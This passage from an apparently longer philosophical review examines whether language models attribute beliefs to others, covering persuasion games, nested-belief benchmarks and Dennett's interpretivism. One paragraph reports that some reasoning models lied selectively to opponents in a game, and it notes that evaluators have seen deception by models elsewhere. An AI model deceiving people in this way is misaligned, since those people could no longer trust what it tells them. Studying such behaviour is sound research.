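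The target is a program that always picks the best proposal by its own values. It answers questions about what it knows and wants, but it never volunteers anything. In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader can see the target's knowledge and values on the screen. In the "hidden" version, the persuader has to ask. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with this probability:

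P(win) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of mentioning neither of the two harmful facts, and the second is the chance of mentioning both needed ones. The product is highest at six facts, where it is 7.5%.

In 2025, the reasoning model o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games and people won 22%. In the hidden games, people won 29%, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with o3 and added two experiments in which people replaced the program as the target. In one, the targets played a role with assigned values, and in the other they kept their own.

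| Target | Knowledge and values | o3 wins | People win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

o3 did no better than chance against the program with hidden values. It stated 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game, whereas people stated 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. It often revealed too much because it stated many facts with little information to guide it.

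With human targets, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders. Each condition had only 18 to 62 games, though, and the differences in games where the target's values were hidden could be due to chance. When the human targets had assigned values that the persuader could not see, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game and still won half the time. Moore and colleagues calculated how the program would have responded to the same messages, and found that it would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of those games. People volunteered information, and they may have gone along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good to them. Those who used their own values instead of assigned ones could also change their minds about what mattered.

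A behaviourist who had learned only that a stream of plausible arguments tends to produce agreement would therefore have a fair chance of persuading people in this game, so o3's record with people doesn't justify a second-order description. That approach fails against the program, because the target's knowledge and values differ from game to game and the persuader can't rely on what worked last time. Dennett requires a case in which a behaviourist would have failed. The game against the program is close to such a case, but o3 also failed at it.

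The 2025 study gives some reason to doubt that o3 has no grasp of what others believe and want. In 20 hidden games, o1-preview won 80% when it had to choose explicitly on each turn between revealing a fact and asking a question, compared with about 20% normally. It won 60% after reading an example of a well-played game. It could plan well once it had the target's knowledge and values, but it seldom asked for them unprompted. Moore and colleagues think that knowing what to ask is essential to theory of mind, because it requires recognizing what one doesn't know about the other person. That seems right, but models also learn from conversations in which people usually volunteer relevant information. People lost 71% of these games, so losing is weak evidence that a player has no theory of mind.

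### Asking, telling and lying

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models with a game that has fewer possible moves. The model and a teammate, B, play against C and D. The players see objects go into containers and move between them, but miss whatever happens while they are out of the room. At the end, one player must say what a certain container holds, and a correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before that, the model can ask someone about a container, tell someone what it contains, or pass. Asking or telling subtracts half a point, so telling B helps the team only if B would otherwise answer incorrectly.

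Without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 chose the right action about half the time, no better than guessing. Some newer ones were as good at judging what others knew as ten human players recruited from online groups about AI alignment. With reasoning, the best models made almost no mistakes.

A control experiment shows that models are better at identifying a teammate's belief than at acting on it. When Ackerman asked six models, without reasoning, what a mistaken teammate, B, believed was in the container, they were right 99.7% of the time. In the game itself, similar models had to tell B the truth when B was mistaken and pass when B was right. They chose correctly only 64% of the time, because they tended to tell B what was in the container even when B was already right.

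Ackerman also lengthened the scenarios. Extra events that changed nobody's knowledge made little difference to models answering without reasoning, but extra changes in what someone knew or believed lowered their scores. Both kinds of addition should affect a model similarly if it only matches a scenario's general appearance. The finding suggests that the successful models tracked each player's knowledge, though records of who saw what would be enough to explain it.

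The opponents give the model a reason to deceive. If C has to answer and is right about the container, a lie that C believes saves a point and loses half a point. If C is already wrong, a lie is a waste. The rules state that players need not tell the truth, but they don't suggest lying. Even so, some advanced reasoning models lied when C was right and passed when C was wrong. The latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, perhaps because of how their developers had trained their character. Safety evaluators have also reported deception by models in other settings.

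Dennett would look to deception first for evidence of a second-order system. The natural description of a strategic lie is that the model wants C to believe something false. A simpler description, that the model tells opponents false things, doesn't fit, because it predicts lies whether or not C is already mistaken. Since each scenario started fresh, the model could not have learned during the game that lying to C works, the way the dog had learned about the door.

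The models could have made much the same choices by following a rule to lie if the opponent was present for the last change and pass otherwise. The training text also contains many stories of people tricking a rival, so Ackerman does not rule out that the models were following a familiar pattern. Selective lying is better evidence than a correct answer about Sally, but it falls short of what Dennett asked of the dog, a trick without such precedents.

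### Recognising one's own ignorance

In another part of Ackerman's game, the model itself has to name the contents. If it stayed in the room, it knows them and should pass. If it left while others stayed, someone may have changed the contents, so it should ask B. Without reasoning, no model did clearly better than chance, not even those that matched people in judging what B knew. Asking the models directly whether they knew the contents hardly helped, as they were right only 61.5% of the time. With reasoning, several reached the human level, and they succeeded more often when they wrote about themselves as "I" than as "you".

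Ackerman concludes that the models have a specific difficulty in seeing themselves as players bound by the same rules as everyone else. But the comparison is not quite even. When B misses a change, the text describes it, so the model can infer that B's information is out of date. When the model's own character leaves, the text still reports who enters or leaves the room but not what happens to the objects, so the model has to consider unmentioned changes. The difficulty might therefore lie in imagining unseen changes rather than in thinking about oneself. Researchers could separate the two explanations with a scenario in which B and the model's character both leave the room and the model has to say whether B knows what the container now holds.

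Self-knowledge is more directly relevant to self-consciousness than to reciprocity, but dealing with other people also depends on it. To ask B what is in the bag, a player has to realise that B may know something the player doesn't. As a persuader in MindGames, o3 had a similar problem and kept stating facts before finding out what its target knew and wanted.

### What a decisive test would rule out

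None of these experiments excludes every system that merely knows which actions produce which responses. Between them, they suggest what an experiment would need in order to do so:

- **A different partner each time.** The partner's knowledge and wishes should vary at random, as they do in MindGames, so that no standard approach wins.
- **No rewards for rhetoric.** The partner should not give in to a flood of arguments or volunteer what the player ought to find out.
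- **A goal that doesn't mention beliefs.** The player should have to discover that changing someone's belief would help. In the experiment by Slater and colleagues, the instructions name the belief.
- **Beliefs that lead to action.** The partner should act on its beliefs and desires together, and should form beliefs by inference and hearsay as well as by sight, so that a record of where it last saw something is not enough.
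- **A mindless competitor.** Researchers should run a simple learning program on the same task, as Riemer and colleagues did. If the program does as well as the model, the model's score is no evidence that it attributes beliefs.

A model that passed the test could still be following a very long list of rules, but the list would have to cover combinations of partners, goals and sources of information that were new to the model. A second-order description of the model would then meet the standard adapted from Bennett.

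Even this test would leave out the mutual side of reciprocity. The program in MindGames accepts every message as true, without any check on why the persuader has mentioned only two facts. To persuade a more suspicious partner, one that questioned the choice of facts, the persuader would have to consider what the partner thinks the persuader is trying to do.

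## Tests with several levels of nested belief

Dennett's 1976 essay requires three nested mental states for genuine reciprocity, such as a persuader's belief about what a suspicious partner thinks the persuader intends. Several groups have tested whether language models can follow stories with at least this much nesting, as in "Anna thinks that Ben hopes that Carla knows". The best models answer many such questions correctly, but most published questions are easier than they look. Even a hard question tests whether a model understands other people's nested states, not whether it has nested intentions of its own.

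### GPT-4 and 29,259 people

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each about three to five people in situations such as a rivalry at work, an affair or a death. Each story has twenty true-or-false statements. Ten concern what the characters think, want or feel, with one true and one false at each level of nesting from two to six. The other ten are controls that combine two to six plain facts from the story. If a reader judges the long factual statements correctly but not the nested ones, sentence length and memory probably don't explain the errors.

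Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) explain in their preprint that a statement's level is the number of mental states involved, starting with that of whoever is answering. "I think you believe that she knows" is at level three. Dennett counts the same way, so we can compare their levels directly with his. For tests whose levels include only the characters' mental states, we have to add one to the level.

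The human participants were adults in the UK with English as a first language. Each read one story and judged one statement, so about 209 people judged each statement. The researchers tested five models, all since replaced, between February 2023 and January 2024, and compared the probabilities each model gave to "true" and "false". They tested each model on the 14 statements at each level with four versions of the instructions, so each score below is based on 56 answers.

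| Level | PaLM | Flan-PaLM | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 55% | 95% | 52% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 59% | 79% | 57% | 73% | 82% |
| 5 | 61% | 77% | 59% | 82% | 98% |
| 6 | 57% | 71% | 41% | 93% | 82% |

The fifth model, Google's LaMDA, answered "true" every time and so got half the statements right. On the factual controls, people scored 97.5%, GPT-4 94.3% and Flan-PaLM 93.6%. All three scored several points lower on the statements about minds, so nesting seems to add some difficulty beyond length. GPT-3.5 and PaLM scored only about 60% on the factual controls, so their low scores on the nested statements are weak evidence about their theory of mind.

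Street and colleagues write that GPT-4 exceeds adult performance at level six, but the difference, 52 correct answers against 46, was not statistically significant in their own test. The only significant difference between GPT-4 and adults was at level five, where adults did better.

The human scores also measure whether the majority answer to each statement was correct, not how many people answered correctly. If 60% of people had judged each statement correctly, the human score would have been 100%. GPT-4 therefore matched the majority vote of many readers, which is usually harder than matching a typical reader.

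Surprisingly, people did better at level five than at level four. Street and colleagues suggest that people may begin to use a new cognitive process at level five. A recount of the levels, described below, offers a simpler explanation.

### Counting the levels in one statement

De Haan and colleagues gave reasoning models the Imposing Memory test, the older test on which Street and colleagues based theirs. In one story, Hannah comes late to lunch and asks for the free chair next to Ama, who says she is saving it for Abi. Hannah tells Carolyn that Abi went home sick that morning. Carolyn replies that Ama was in a rehearsal all morning, so she probably didn't know. The model then has to say whether Hannah is right to say that she thought Ama knew that Abi had gone home sick. A model that correctly answers yes should have this belief:

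1. The model *believes*
2. that Hannah *thought*
3. that Ama *knew* that Abi had gone home sick.

Abi's going home is a plain fact and adds no level, so this is a third-order belief for Dennett.

One model answered "no" because Ama did not know. It was right about Ama but ignored Hannah, who was also part of the question. A second-order belief about Ama leads to "no" and the third-order belief leads to "yes", so a correct answer is evidence for the third-order belief. The evidence is limited because a guess would be right half the time.

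A correct "no" can be weaker evidence that a model tracks nested beliefs. Another question, a fourth-order one, was whether Ama thought that Matthias believed that Hannah liked him. Claude correctly answered no, explaining in its summary that the story never mentions such a belief. Claude had to understand the question to notice this, but it did not have to work out what anyone thought about anyone else's beliefs.

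Claude correctly answered every question in this test, from level two to level five, with reasoning switched on. GPT-5, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek R1 made mistakes on the nested questions only at level three. The test had few questions, and the models tended to miss the same ones, so a question's wording may have affected the results more than its level did.

### Deep questions with shallow answers

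*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake being moved, and each knows that the others were watching, the answer is where the cake actually is. A model can then get the question right from the cake's location alone, without the fifth-order belief that Dennett would seem to require.

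To detect such questions, You and colleagues calculate what they call the effective order:

1. Build up the question one person at a time: where Amy thinks the cake is, where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on.
2. For each of these shorter questions, find the latest event in the story that settles the answer.
3. Count how many different events there are.

Suppose Amy and Ben watch someone put a cake in a tin. Ben leaves, and Amy moves the cake to a cupboard. The move determines where Amy thinks the cake is, but the earlier placement in the tin determines where she thinks Ben thinks it is, so the effective order is two. If Ben had stayed to watch, the move would determine both, and the effective order would be one.

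In *Hi-ToM* (2023), Wu, He and colleagues reported that models did worse as questions became more deeply nested. The deepest questions name four people, but only 2.5% of these questions have an effective order of four. In 85% of the deepest questions, the right answer is also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location. Tests for people have the same weakness. In a 2023 study by Ross Wilson and colleagues, cited by You and colleagues, scores fell sharply once such shortcuts no longer worked.

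You et al. also checked the level labels on the stories by Street et al. The labels for levels two to four are correct by Dennett's count, but the statements at levels five and six contain only four or five nested mental states. The labels were based on the number of mental verbs, including verbs that are not nested, as in "Anna hopes and Ben fears". The average effective order at level six was two. In 10 of the 21 true statements with at least four nested states, the nested thought appears explicitly in the story. The effective orders are approximate because a language model did part of this analysis.

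The recount would explain why scores did not fall steadily after level four, since the statements barely got deeper. It also means GPT-4's 93% score is not evidence of sixth-order reasoning, because no statement required it.

### Harder questions and reasoning models

You et al. then wrote 1,000 questions in which every added person requires a separate event. In September 2026 they gave the questions to GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning. Twenty people answered questions about three of the stories. The table uses Dennett's count, which is one higher than the count You et al. use.

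| Order | GPT-6 Sol | Average of the four models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.0% | 73.5% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 62.0% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| 4 | 58.5% | 43.6% | 58.3% |
| 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 36.0% | 21.9% | 11.7% |

People could not reread the stories while answering, so the comparison is unfair to them. Still, they scored 41.7% on fifth-order questions that allowed a shortcut and 6.7% on those that did not, which suggests that their accuracy depended heavily on shortcuts.

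Wrong answers were often correct for a question with fewer levels of belief, much like the one about Ama. In two smaller open models that You and colleagues examined, 75% and 50% of the wrong answers to fifth-order questions were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. *Mind the Perspective*, a 2026 paper on prompting methods, points out that a question about what Alice thinks Bob will do depends on what Alice thinks Bob believes, which may differ from what he actually believes.

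With reasoning switched on, the four main models averaged 60.5% on fifth-order questions and 57.9% on sixth-order ones, on the prose stories alone. Much of the earlier failure was therefore not due to a fixed limit on depth. Answer format also mattered, mainly for Claude Opus 5.5, whose score on the prose questions rose from 35% to 89% when it could choose from seven options. The other models changed much less. Options can help a model eliminate wrong answers, but here they could include the answers to shallower questions, so elimination may not explain all of the improvement.

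An earlier comparison by Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, suggested that reasoning makes models worse at nested beliefs. It used the questions from Wu and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 scored 99.6% on questions about where an object really was, but 46.7% on questions naming four people. On the four-person questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 19.6%, while the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.8%. Gong and colleagues concluded that long deliberation hurts performance on theory-of-mind tasks.

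Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens, and R1's wrong answers were mostly between 8,000 and 10,000 characters long, which is roughly where that limit falls. Many may simply have been cut off. The answer key is also unreliable. You and colleagues found that 55 of the 120 deepest questions appear twice with different "correct" answers, so a model that answers both copies alike can score at most:

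(65 × 2 + 55) / 240 = 77%

The gains from reasoning on the newer questions are better evidence about current models.

It is less clear how much depth matters for reciprocity. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett thought that only the step to the second order was big. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* describes networks trained only on second-order questions, by Dennett's count. They lost the most accuracy on third-order questions and less on fourth-order ones, which the paper interprets as a qualitative leap at the third order. That would fit Dennett's earlier view better than the one in *Kinds of Minds*, but accuracy can also drop sharply just because a task is harder.

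### Following a story and meaning something

Even a perfect score would not show whether a model has the third-order intention that Dennett takes from Grice, in which a speaker intends a listener to recognise what the speaker intends. Such a speaker wants something from the listener and relies on the listener to notice this. In the lunch story, the model has a belief about Hannah's thought about Ama, but it does not need to want anything from either of them, and they have no attitude towards the model. The models tested by Street and colleagues did not even have to address anyone, because the researchers read the answers from the probabilities of "true" and "false".

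A simple program can handle the nested content by searching records of what happened, who saw it and who knew that they had seen it. Even if we call these records beliefs about beliefs, the program has no intention of getting anyone to recognise anything. To answer the question about Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan, a program by You and colleagues searches backwards for the latest event that this whole chain of people covers, and returns the location recorded there. With correct records, it answered all 90 questions in one set, some of them naming five people.

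The twenty human participants are the opposite case. They got fewer than a third of the third-order questions right, yet they typed their answers for researchers to read and presumably intended the researchers to recognise them as answers. On Dennett's account, that requires a third-order intention, which need not be conscious. So people can evidently have third-order intentions without being good at puzzles about third-order beliefs.

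One could object that psychologists also test people with stories, and we don't dismiss an adult's correct answers as mere skill with sentences. Street and colleagues cite studies in which people who do better on higher-order tests tend to have more close relationships and greater social competence. Communication also seems to require nested understanding. On Grice's account, a listener who understands a speaker believes that the speaker intends the listener to recognise the speaker's intention, which is a fourth-order belief.

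Understanding a speaker in Grice's sense requires some ability to represent nested mental states. The models' success on these tests therefore removes one reason to think that they can't understand speakers in this way, but it doesn't show that they use this ability when someone is talking to them.

We can infer more from a story test when a person takes it, because we know from experience that people who understand such stories usually also talk to others with intentions of their own. But the inference can fail even for people. Street and colleagues note that autistic people often pass explicit tests but have difficulty applying the same reasoning spontaneously. They also warn that success with third-person stories may not carry over to dialogue. We have a specific reason to be cautious about language models, since some have described a person's belief correctly and then failed to act on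 it.

A better test would make the model's success depend on whether someone recognises its intention. Suppose a model is trying to get an engineer to inspect a faulty pump. It can tell her about the fault or leave the sensor log where she will find it. If she trusts the model, either method will work. If she suspects that it invents faults to get attention, telling her will fail because she will recognise what it is trying to do, while the log may still convince her. A model that switched to the log for this reason would be taking into account what she thinks it intends. To show that it could also communicate in Grice's sense, the model would have to choose to tell her in a case where the log alone was not enough and she had to understand that the model was asking for her help.

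## What it takes to attribute a belief

Suppose a model passed every test described so far, including the one with the engineer and the faulty pump. Researchers could agree on all the results and still disagree about whether the model attributes beliefs to anyone. Getting from test results to Dennett's reciprocity condition takes an argument with four premises:

1. The model gives correct answers to false-belief stories, true-belief controls and altered tasks.
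2. Second-order descriptions, such as "the model believes that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate", predict these answers better than any simpler description.
3. If second-order descriptions predict a system's behaviour best, the system has beliefs about others' beliefs.
4. A system that has beliefs about others' beliefs meets the reciprocity condition.

Ullman denied premise 1 for GPT-3.5, and the evidence supports him, but newer reasoning models come much closer to satisfying it. Pang and colleagues doubt premise 2 because they think learned associations could explain the answers. Ullman relies on a counterexample to premise 3, Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a stored list. *Noosemia* (2025), a paper on why people see intentions in generative AI, also rejects premise 3, on the grounds that models simulate theory of mind without the cognitive architecture that produces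 it in people.

Kosinski can't accept premise 3 as it stands either, because he denies that a single Chinese Room would have theory of mind even if it passed the tests. Dennett disputes premise 4, at least in the passage where he says that genuine reciprocity requires third-order intentionality. De Haan and colleagues avoid the dispute by following Turing and judging by behaviour.

### Three descriptions of the same answers

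Premise 2 is the one that test results can settle. We can apply Morgan's canon, which favours the lowest-order description that fits, to two descriptions of a model's answers to the popcorn stories. One is "the model answers with whatever Sam last read", which doesn't mention her beliefs. The other is "the model believes that Sam believes X", where X is whatever a sensible person in Sam's position would conclude. The last column of the table gives the word to which GPT-3.5 assigned the higher probability in Kosinski's and Ullman's experiments.

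| Story | "Answers with what Sam last read" | "Believes that Sam believes" | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed bag, misleading label | chocolate | chocolate | chocolate |
| Sam then opens the bag and looks | chocolate | popcorn | popcorn |
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | popcorn | chocolate |
| A friend has told Sam what is inside | chocolate | popcorn | chocolate |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | chocolate | popcorn | chocolate |
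| Sam cannot read | no prediction | neither word | chocolate |

The two descriptions predict the same answer in the original story, and also in a control where the label is correct, so neither story can separate them. Of GPT-3.5's answers to the other five stories, the rule about reading predicts three, the description in terms of belief predicts one, and neither predicts the remaining one. For the answer that the belief description predicts, Kosinski asked what Sam loves eating, not what she believes.

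A slightly longer rule fits all six answers: the model goes by the last thing Sam read, saw or heard, and treats a label as read even if Sam can't read. This rule still makes no reference to beliefs, so it is preferable under the canon. Its close fit is suspect because it was made to fit these six answers, but it also predicts that GPT-3.5 will answer "popcorn" if the friend speaks after Sam has read the label. GPT-4 showed a trace of this order effect in Kosinski's controls.

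The rule hardly applies to the stories with the cat, where nobody reads anything. In those, GPT-3.5 mostly named the place where the cat was first, except when John watched Mark move the cat. A full description of GPT-3.5 would therefore need several rules, while "believes that John believes" is a single phrase. But that phrase gives the wrong answer for all of Ullman's cat stories, so a short list of rules that works is better.

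A model that passes every test gives the answers in the middle column, and the simple rule about reading is wrong in four of the six stories. We could repair the rule by adding clauses for transparent bags, trusted friends and people who wrote the label themselves. Each clause would cover another way of finding out what is in a bag, and these ways have only their effect on Sam's beliefs in common. By the standard adapted from Bennett, this makes a second-order description of the model legitimate.

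A third possible description is that the model detects when a record is outdated. Sahin and colleagues found attention heads that do this for people, photographs and Python lists. In stories about a moved object, this description predicts the same answers as the one in terms of belief, and it seems to require fewer assumptions.

The popcorn story does not quite fit this description, because the label was wrong from the start rather than out of date. We have to widen the description to "notices that a record does not match the world", which is close to how Sahin and colleagues describe the signal, although all their stories involve a change. Now suppose Sam's cousin lies and tells her the bag is full of pretzels, and Sam trusts her cousin more than the label. The right answer is then "pretzels". A mismatch alone is a reason not to answer "popcorn", but it is no reason to prefer "pretzels"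 to "chocolate".

To predict "pretzels", we have to add to the third description whose record it is, what it contains and which sources its owner trusts. The third description then says the same thing as the second in different words. The modest description may be enough for Qwen and its three simple storylines, but it would not be enough for a model that also handled lies, hearsay and inference.

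### Real patterns

Interpretivism is the view that to have a belief is to behave in ways we can reliably predict by attributing that belief. If this view is right, premise 3 is true almost by definition. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a recent version from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

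In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that beliefs are more than a convenient fiction, using the example of pictures made of 900 dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, and added a different amount of random error to each picture. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57 and 88" takes far fewer. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone finds that description. In the picture with the most errors, the list of exceptions is so long that the description saves nothing.

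We can apply the same measure to test answers. Kosinski's 40 tasks ask for 640 choices between two words, so a complete record of a model's choices takes 640 bits. Someone who knows that the model answers factual questions with the facts and belief questions with the character's belief needs only the exceptions. If a fraction e of the answers are exceptions, scattered at random, the shortest code for them takes about

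640 × [−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)] bits

This comes to about 90 bits if 2% of the answers are wrong, 300 bits if 10% are wrong, and the full 640 bits if half are wrong. If the models' errors were spread evenly, GPT-4's score on the tasks would correspond to an error rate of roughly 2% and GPT-3.5's to roughly 10%. By this measure, both models' answers contained a real pattern of belief attribution, but GPT-3.5's was much noisier.

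The canon favoured a different description of GPT-3.5, but Dennett explains how both descriptions can be right. He imagines Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones takes for noise, and uses a more complicated pattern to make fewer errors. Both get rich, so both patterns are real. Likewise, two interpreters could attribute different beliefs to the same woman, Ella, and predict different actions, yet do equally well in the long run. In such a case, Dennett thinks, there is no deeper fact about what she really believes.

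If so, there may sometimes be no fact about whether a model attributes beliefs or follows rules. That is a serious problem if the answer is supposed to help decide whether something is a person. Dennett could reply that the problem arises only when the rival descriptions predict equally well across many kinds of stories, which they didn't for GPT-3.5 and wouldn't for a model that passed every test.

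Dennett also argues that a system can really play chess even if a simple rule explains everything it does, which answers the objection that a language model is only arithmetic. His example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is on or off. The only rule is that, at each step, a square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, one with exactly three turns on or stays on, and all others turn off or stay off. Yet on a large enough grid one can build a general-purpose computer and have it play chess against itself. Someone who knows that it plays chess can predict what the grid will do by looking for good moves, which is far easier than calculating trillions of squares.

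Some writers apply Dennett's approach directly to language models. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* calls the intentional stance the best available tool for explaining what the models do. *Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models* draws on both Dennett and the philosopher Richard Rorty, and holds that "real" understanding consists of attributions people make because these simplify complicated processes and help with prediction. But Dennett and Rorty are harder to combine than this suggests. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett objects that Rorty cannot explain the difference between everyday psychology and astrology. Both are popular and find patterns everywhere, but nobody has got rich by betting on astrology's patterns. An attribution therefore has to predict well; it isn't enough that people find it natural to make.

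### A test of whether models have beliefs at all

Smolin and Wilder turned the interpretivist definition into an experiment. They gave language models 500 cases of each of three problems: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social-science experiment had the higher average result. They asked 16 questions about each case, some requiring a probability and others a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet at given odds.

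They then supposed that one number, z, stands for how strongly the model believes that the answer is yes. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is

log odds of choosing yes = a + b × log odds of z

For each question, the constants a and b are the same in every case, so only z can explain why a model treats two patients differently. With a flexible enough formula, a single number could encode any behaviour, much as one can always invent a belief that explains why a lectern stays where it is. Smolin and Wilder therefore allowed only simple relationships, in which a stronger belief always shifts a given decision in the same direction.

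They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second number did not improve the predictions. For the best models, the method also worked on a new area with a style of question the formula had not been fitted to.

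This is good evidence that ascribing beliefs to capable models is useful, at least for yes-or-no matters. But the beliefs are about kidneys and werewolves, not about what anyone believes. One could run the same experiment on Sam, with z standing for how strongly the model takes her to believe that the bag is full of chocolate. One would estimate z from what the model expects her to say, then use it to predict whether the model expects her to be surprised, or to keep the bag away from a friend who is allergic to chocolate. The results with Mary and the mouldy crisps suggest that many models would have done badly, since they recognised her ignorance but often failed to use it to predict what she would do.

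### What representationalists would look for

Representationalists reject premise 3 because they think a belief requires an inner state with the right content and causal role. The best-known of them, Jerry Fodor, thought of beliefs as sentences in a "language of thought" written in the brain. As Dennett describes this view, the pattern we see in people's behaviour is a blurred version of an orderly process inside them, and without that process we would learn nothing about reality from the pattern.

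Representationalism easily explains what is wrong with Block's machine. Nothing in it stands for Sally's belief, because it stores only whole conversations. It also explains why people who can think that Sam believes Anna is happy can usually think that Anna believes Sam is happy. They use the same parts in a different order. For a model that answers the popcorn question, a representationalist would want to find a state with several features:

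- It carries the content "chocolate, according to Sam", and differs from the state the model is in when the bag really does contain chocolate.
- It arises whether Sam reads the label, hears from her cousin or looks inside another bag from the same shop.
- It affects every answer that depends on what Sam believes, and changing it changes those answers.
- Its parts recur in other thoughts, such as "chocolate, according to Ben" and "what Sam wants".

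Experiments on open models have found some of these features. One group found that the same directions control both stated beliefs and beliefs inferred from what a character saw, and another traced how Llama 3 distinguishes Bob's drink from Carla's. So far, nobody seems to have found all the features together in one model.

The case is simpler for language agents, which store their observations and plans as English sentences and use a language model to reason with them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that such agents satisfy Fodor's conditions, since "their language of thought is English!" If an agent has a note in its memory that Sam thinks the bag holds chocolate, and reads the note before deciding what to tell her, a follower of Fodor would find it hard to deny that the note is a belief about a belief. *AI Wellbeing* also mentions stricter opponents, psychofunctionalists, who think scientific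 psychology should determine what belief is. They might deny that the agent has such a belief because its internal workings differ so much from ours.

Dennett thinks representationalists ask for more than the evidence supports. He made a second set of dot pictures by nearly the reverse method. The program scattered black dots loosely around five centres, then repeatedly picked a small window and gave every dot in it the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although the program had no instruction to draw them. Dennett and the philosopher Paul Churchland suspect that, because words are discrete, what people say similarly makes their beliefs look more definite than whatever lies behind them in the brain.

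False-belief tests can mislead us in the same way. A model that must choose between "chocolate" and "popcorn" will produce a definite word even if its internal state is mixed. But an interpretivist also has good reason to examine the model's internals, because the mechanism affects how well a description will predict the model's answer to the next story. If the model just copies the label, ascriptions of belief will stop predicting its answers once Sam has a reason to ignore the label. The two camps disagree about what a belief is, but would often want the same experiments.

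### Human answers and human computations

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue that much of the dispute over whether models have theory of mind comes from using the term for different things. People infer someone's mental state from what that person does. A researcher can ask whether a model reaches the same conclusions as people, or whether it reaches them by the same computation. Both sides can be right, because most of the evidence in favour of the models concerns their conclusions, while most of the evidence against them is meant to show that their computation differs from people's.

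A still stronger claim is that the computation is a theory in the full sense, a model of how beliefs and desires cause actions which one can run backwards. Psychologists often express this with Bayes' rule:

P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

We work out why Sam walked past the bag by estimating how likely she would be to walk past it if she believed it held chocolate, then weighting this likelihood by how likely she was to have that belief in the first place.

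Hu, Sosa and Ullman think theory-of-mind tests should be about computation. Their example is the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If it touches its own forehead, researchers conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but this would not make the test less valid for animals. Ullman had given a similar answer to Kosinski's dilemma.

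They add that developers can make a model look better without changing how it works by correcting each failure as they find it, like adding entries to a memorised multiplication table. They call this "training away" a test. Better tests would check whether a model applies a principle to new situations. In one such benchmark, a system learns that a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, and must then expect the character to go through a hole in a barrier.

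This standard is too strict for deciding whether a model attributes beliefs, though it is right for someone who wants to use language models to study human thought. As Hu, Sosa and Ullman acknowledge, psychologists don't agree on how people attribute beliefs. Some think people use a theory, some think they imagine themselves in the other person's place, and some think they go more directly from visible cues to mental states. If Anna uses a theory and Ben uses his imagination, both still attribute beliefs to Sam, so the ability can't depend on one particular procedure. *Understanding Large Language Models* similarly argues that theory of mind varies among people with culture and neurological differences, so we should expect a system that perceives and processes the world differently to show it in a different form.

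Still, the robot and Block's machine show that not every procedure counts as attributing a belief. A reasonable requirement is that the procedure use Sam's evidence to work out what she believes before answering, and that the result be available for more than one purpose. A non-human method could do this. *Noosemia* is right that language models lack the architecture behind human mentalising, but that supports its conclusion only if nothing else could meet the requirement.

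### A system with no beliefs of its own

A belief about Sam's belief is itself a belief, so if language models have no beliefs, they can't have any about what Sam believes, however well they do on the tests. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, hold that it makes little sense to speak literally of a dialogue agent's beliefs. People learn language while living in a world they share with other speakers, whereas a language model is a disembodied network that has learned to continue text. One might add that a bare language model can't check a belief by looking in the bag and then change its mind, as a believer can.

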